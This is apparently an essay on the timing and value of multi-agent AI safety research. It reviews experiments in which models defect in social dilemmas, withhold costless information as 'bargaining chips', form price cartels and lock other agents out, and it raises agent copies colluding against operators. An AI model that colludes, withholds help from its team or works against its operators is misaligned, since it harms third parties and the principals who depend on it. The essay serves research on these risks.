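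### What simple games can still test

The joint funding call of June 2026 excludes toy systems, which Schmidt Sciences defines as proposals that do not study the most advanced agents under realistic conditions, such as those using repeated matrix games or simple auctions. It makes an exception for projects with a "concrete and credible methodology" for extending the results to agents with tools and lasting memory in realistic environments. The call affects which experiments researchers can afford to run. Its research agenda also cites Tilli's work, but this isn't independent support for her argument because her employer is one of the funders.

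The best defence of simple games is that they can test a precise hypothesis, a use that Tilli also accepts. In theory, multiplying the payoffs should not change a player's behaviour, so Han and colleagues could use this prediction to test whether a cooperation rate is a fixed trait of a model. No comparable prediction exists for a team of agents writing software. One clear failure is enough to reject a general claim such as "this model cooperates", although even many successes would leave the model's behaviour elsewhere uncertain.

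Simple games also make it easier to catch a wrong explanation. In one of Bin Tareaf's experiments, 24 agents had to settle on a shared name from a list of ten. Every agent saw the names in the same order, and several models agreed from the first interaction. They seemed to be recalling a known result without negotiating. When each agent saw its own random order, five models that had needed 50 interactions, the fewest the test could register, took 75 to 129, so some negotiation did take place without the shared order. This check took a few hours of computing. In a workspace with thousands of messages and files, the researcher might never have noticed that the order mattered.

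A simple game is most useful when it yields a testable prediction about a realistic setting. In CoopEval, for example, enforceable contracts made selfish models contribute to a shared pool. The Anthropic agents that flooded a job system with requests faced a similar dilemma, since each gained by sending more but all lost when everyone did. If the game result carries over, those agents should agree to a contract that charges for each request, and then send fewer. Researchers could predict the size of the reduction, then run the job system with and without the contract.

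## Does work on today's models pay off when more capable agents arrive?

Agents are improving so quickly that most people may have switched to other models before a two-year study ends. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the pace for METR using "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are mostly in software, the best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year and a hundredfold over a two-year grant.

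The doubling time is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. No variation in the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

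Performance on METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's measurements with data on AI performance inside two companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Software can't easily check whether an agent trusted the right partner, so skill at dealing with other agents may improve at a different rate.

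### The argument for starting early

Supporters of early work give three main reasons. One is that researchers can now experiment on the agents they are worried about. Economists and military planners have long simulated groups of people with simpler stand-ins, but an AI agent can take part in the experiment itself. These experiments may also reveal effects that appear only in large, detailed systems, and theorists can then try to explain those effects.

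Another reason is that testbeds and skills take time to build. Researchers learn which laboratory results carry over to the real world mainly by trial and error, and waiting for better agents would delay this learning. The last reason is that most alignment research concerns single agents, so one more researcher may achieve more by studying interactions between agents. This reason became weaker in June 2026, when funders offered up to $10 million for such work.

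Supporters conceded at the outset that the agents and experiments of the time were not good enough to give the signal they needed. They wanted to start anyway, so that the knowledge and infrastructure would be ready when better agents arrived. Their case therefore depends on how much of that knowledge and infrastructure remains useful with stronger agents.

The payoff also depends on three conditions. First, no single AI system comes to dominate. A dominant system's goals would matter much more than its dealings with other agents. Second, developers can align single agents well enough. A contract between two agents does little for people if both agents are working against their principals. Third, sufficiently intelligent agents do not solve coordination problems automatically. If they did, the problems would disappear without any research.

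Even if all three hold, the work faces five obstacles:

- *Computing.* Researchers can try only a tiny share of the possible groups, rules and starting points.
- *Realism against safety.* Giving agents access to the internet makes an experiment more realistic and more dangerous.
- *Evaluation.* Large experiments produce more text than people can read, so AI has to help interpret it.
- *Modest findings.* The work may show that some rule makes a bad outcome slightly more likely without uncovering a danger that nobody had considered.
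- *Something more basic.* The systems may be too chaotic to predict, the engineering too laborious, or the time before deployment too short.

Falling model prices have eased the first obstacle. The OpenAI incident showed that the second obstacle is serious. The fourth looks less serious than it once did. Few people would have guessed, for example, that agents could pass on a preference for lions through conversations about numbers. Given METR's figures, lack of time is the most worrying part of the fifth obstacle.

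### Does coordination improve with ability?

The third condition is the easiest to test now, by giving the same task to weaker and stronger models. Anthropic did this with a task in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two investments. Each agent had some facts that all four shared and some that no other agent had. The shared facts favoured the worse option.

Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All four know the same two points in Ann's favour, and each also knows a different point in Ben's favour. Each agent therefore knows more reasons to hire Ann, but together they know four reasons to hire Ben and only two to hire Ann. They discover this only if they mention their private facts and take each other's seriously.

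Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time, over 400 attempts. Groups running on the other Claude models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed because of how they shared or weighed information. This kind of failure is also well known in human groups, whose discussions tend to converge on what everyone already knows.

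A second experiment tested whether an agent could detect a lying source. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62 per cent. Newer models generally did better.

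A model that simply became more trusting would do better on the task where only one agent has the crucial fact, but worse on the task where an agent lies. Mythos 5 did well on both, which suggests that it was better at judging which agents to believe. It also reached a truce in almost every run of the experiment with incompatible tasks, though sometimes after one agent had locked out the others.

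Anthropic nevertheless concludes that coordination does not naturally emerge from greater intelligence or from aligning individual agents. Its results only partly support this, because more intelligent models did perform better on the hidden-information task. But groups of Mythos 5 agents still scored about 15 points lower than a single well-informed agent. The models also differ in their training, so the comparison cannot show that intelligence caused the improvement.

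### Reasoning and selfishness

In other experiments, models that reason more cooperated less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 one-round prisoner's dilemmas.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model or mode |
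|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 95% | 16% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 3% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking) | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o alone, having it break a decision into steps. In a four-player public goods game with a pot that doubled, GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time with no extra steps and 33 per cent of the time with 15. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Some of the decline may come from that added aim rather than from thinking for longer.

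Defecting in a one-round game can also mean that a model has understood the incentives, so the results from repeated games are more worrying. After ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents had earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents had earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by contributing less, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. If people chose a model by comparing earnings within a mixed group, they would switch to o1 and everyone would earn less.

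Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, added a way for agents to enforce cooperation. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model chose whether to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. Each agent then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pool, which grew by 60 per cent and was shared equally. Agents using Llama 3.3 70B, a non-reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while those using the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

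In one comparison from the same study, however, more reasoning did not make a model contribute less. The average contribution of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest of its three reasoning settings to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest, although contributions at the highest setting varied widely. Earnings still fell, from 43.7 tokens a round to 37.0, probably because agents punished each other more. Each punishment costs the punisher one token and the target three.

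These results show that stronger reasoning does not guarantee cooperation, but they do not show that it generally prevents cooperation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating when it reasoned, so the effect of reasoning probably depends on how the developer trained the model.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed the reason a selfish agent has to defect in a social dilemma. Ten agents, all running on one model, worked for 20 rounds in a simulated company. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed which agents had which pieces. Agents could request and send as much as they liked, and they lost nothing by sending a piece because they kept a copy. Their instructions were to cooperate and maximise the whole company's revenue.

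The best policy is to request everything you need, send whatever others request, and submit each task once it is ready. A simple program that followed this policy completed 204 tasks. A team of language models could fall short because its agents would not share, or because they could not manage their requests and tasks. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues reran the experiment with software making every request, which left agents only to answer requests and submit tasks. They also ran it with software answering every request, which left agents only to make requests and submit tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a share of the program's 204.

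| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

Agents running on o3 could ask for information and use it, since they did almost perfectly when software did the sharing for them. They did badly when they had to share it themselves. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but were poor at asking. Even moderate withholding does a lot of damage when an agent needs several pieces of information. If each request has a 60 per cent chance of an answer, which is about o3's rate, an agent that asks for four pieces gets all of them only 13 per cent of the time.

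The agents' private notes support this reading for o3. About 39 per cent of o3's notes contained language about withholding or bargaining, and in one o3 described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language.

The evidence for unwillingness is much weaker for o3-mini. Its agents completed half the possible tasks when they wrote their own requests but only 17 per cent when software wrote them, although they had no more reason to withhold. Only 0.1 per cent of their notes mentioned withholding. The software asked every holder of every missing piece in every round, so the agents may have struggled with the number of requests. Automating the requests therefore doesn't completely isolate willingness. Even o3's agents submitted only 43 per cent of the tasks for which they had all the pieces when software wrote the requests.

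Small changes to the rules helped without a more intelligent model. Paying the sender a tenth of a task's value for each piece almost tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, and spelling out the best policy doubled GPT-5 mini's output.

Yadav and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's general ability and its team's output. They tested only eight models, so they could easily have missed a positive or negative relationship. All eight date from 2025 or earlier. A similar test on models from late 2026 would show whether the withholding has continued.

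### What survives a change of model

The answer depends on what the research produced.

| Output | What a new model can change | What can remain useful |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | The number itself | A baseline for comparison |
| Benchmark | Its difficulty, if most models now score near the top | Tasks that researchers can make harder |
| Experimental design | Whether models recognise the test | The comparison and its controls |
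| Software | The connection to the model's service | The environment, logging and scoring |
| Theorem | How closely real agents fit its assumptions | The proof |
| Interaction rule | How well agents understand it or get round it | The incentive it creates |

Measured rates go out of date fastest. Claude Opus 5 formed price cartels, for example, but Opus 5.5 did not. Tilli gives a reason to expect this in the Cooperative AI Foundation's essay on agent properties. She argues that the propensities of current models come mainly from training them to be helpful and harmless, so they reveal little about future agents trained for other purposes. She suggests tracking how agents' properties change as they become more goal-directed, and does not conclude that researchers should wait. Old rates can be useful for such tracking. The earlier scores of 17 to 36 per cent on the hidden-information task became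 more informative once Mythos 5 scored 85 per cent.

Benchmarks stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used for its original time horizon estimates took people eight hours or less. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the benchmark was nearly saturated by March. Too few tasks were hard enough to challenge the best model, so the estimate of its time horizon ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours.

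Replacing such tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Multi-agent tests can avoid part of this cost. In a game between agents, stronger opponents make the test harder without anyone writing new tasks. Adding agents or misleading shared facts can likewise make a hidden-information task harder, and a program can calculate the right answer.

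Experimental designs tend to stay useful as models change. Researchers still use Axelrod's tournament format from 1980, and Anthropic took a hidden-information task from research on human groups. Yadav and colleagues' method of automating one side of an exchange could work with any model that sends requests. A design can still lose value if models learn to recognise it, as they often do with famous games.

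Software such as Terrarium stays useful if someone maintains it. The logs matter too, because once a company withdraws a model, researchers can measure new properties of it only from the messages they saved.

A theorem stays true as agents improve, but it may become more or less relevant. CoopEval's theorem about contracts and mediation applies to any players who follow their payoffs, whether or not they are language models. Current agents often make mistakes that such players would not. If later agents make fewer of these mistakes, the theorem will describe their options better than it describes those of the agents in the experiment.

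Work on interaction rules partly carries over to more capable agents. A large enough penalty removes a selfish agent's reason to defect, however intelligent the agent is, but a more capable agent may find a loophole in the contract or a way to avoid detection. The same rule can also affect models differently. When Yadav and colleagues hid team-mates' earnings and some other information, GPT-4.1 mini's output more than doubled, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15 per cent, a drop that chance could explain. Marketplace operators would therefore have to retest a rule when a new model arrived, even if the rule's incentives stayed the same.

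### Reasons to wait, or to do something else

*Later AI will do this research better.* If AI systems can soon design and run these experiments at a fraction of the cost, people might do better to work on something else. There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up research. A METR report on Anthropic, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase.

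Designing a good experiment is harder to automate than writing its code. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" for models a year earlier. If that trend continues, AI could be designing useful experiments before a two-year project ends.

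The prospect of more capable agents is a good reason not to spend years on work that a later model could do in a day. It is a weaker reason to stop measuring today's agents, because later researchers may be unable to run models that companies have withdrawn. People also need ways to check the conclusions of AI systems that do research, especially when a model is testing whether its own copies collude. Companies are also deploying agents now, so they can only use results that already exist.

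*One system may dominate.* If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow until one company's system is far ahead of every rival. Bargaining between agents with different principals would then matter much less. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But the philosopher Toby Ord told Robert Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and that human-level general AI could easily be more than a decade away.

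Experiments on current agents can't settle this disagreement. But even a dominant company would probably run many copies of its system, as OpenAI did in its July cybersecurity test. Research on how copies share mistakes or collude against their operators would still apply, while research on contracts between rival companies' agents might not. What agents do before one system dominates could also affect which system wins and how people control it.

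One objection is that markets will fix the problems that matter. A company loses money when its agents edit the same file or withhold information from each other, so it has good reason to fix these problems itself. This is a strong objection to spending charitable money on making one company's team of agents more productive.

Commercial incentives do not extend to preventing harms that fall on outsiders. Sellers whose agents collude on prices have no commercial reason to fund research that would prevent the collusion. Other problems, such as agents flooding a shared service with requests, require several companies to act together, because a company that restrains its own agents mainly helps its rivals. Companies may also respond only after serious harm has occurred. In August 2026, AI companies' published reports still contained almost no multi-agent safety tests.

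Training agents to cooperate could increase the damage from the collusion that other researchers are trying to prevent. Agents that pool private information well are more useful to a hospital, but also to a price cartel or a group of hackers.

This objection has only a partial answer. Companies will improve teamwork between agents anyway because customers will pay for it, so a small academic project may add little. Researchers can also choose outputs that help defenders more than attackers, such as a test for secret agreements or a rule that makes cheating unprofitable, rather than a new method for training agents to coordinate. Even a test carries some risk, since developers could train agents against it until the agents collude in ways it misses.

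### When to do which work

General arguments about timing also favour some outputs over others. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord calls the main reason to delay "nearsightedness": the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help, so early work may address the wrong problem. He thought it plausible that specific research done too early could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later.

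Other considerations favour starting sooner. It is more useful to discover that a field is heading in the wrong direction before people have spent years on it. Training and organisation bring benefits for longer if they come early, and one early recruit may bring in others. Ord thought work of this kind could be ten times as valuable early on. He saw early research on specific risks as valuable mainly when it served these purposes, for instance by showing whether a risk was credible or by attracting academic attention.

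When Ord wrote, AI experts typically estimated that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. Researchers who study multi-agent systems are less nearsighted now, because they can observe agents that trade, collude and share workspaces. Ord's argument is still a reason to doubt detailed predictions about agents several generations ahead.

He also discusses work whose stages must be done in order, though he is less certain how much this matters. A team might have to build a testbed, find a failure, design a rule against it, test the rule on new models and then persuade marketplaces to adopt it. If each stage took six months, the work would take two and a half years, and adding researchers could only partly shorten it. At METR's doubling rate, time horizons would grow more than 300-fold in that time. To have the rule ready for those more capable agents, the team would have to start with current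 ones.

The pace may change, however, and forecasts have been unreliable even over months. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by year-end. By early March, after a new model scored about 12 hours, she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. METR's November figure was up to 27 hours, close to her January forecast, although METR had changed its tasks.

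In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that uncertainty this deep should influence the whole portfolio of work. Some multi-agent research would then have to be useful within months, while other projects could take years to mature. A team can serve both purposes by automating an experiment and rerunning it on every major model. The first run could warn people about agents already in use. Later runs would show whether the problem was disappearing, with little new work beyond maintenance and checking the results.
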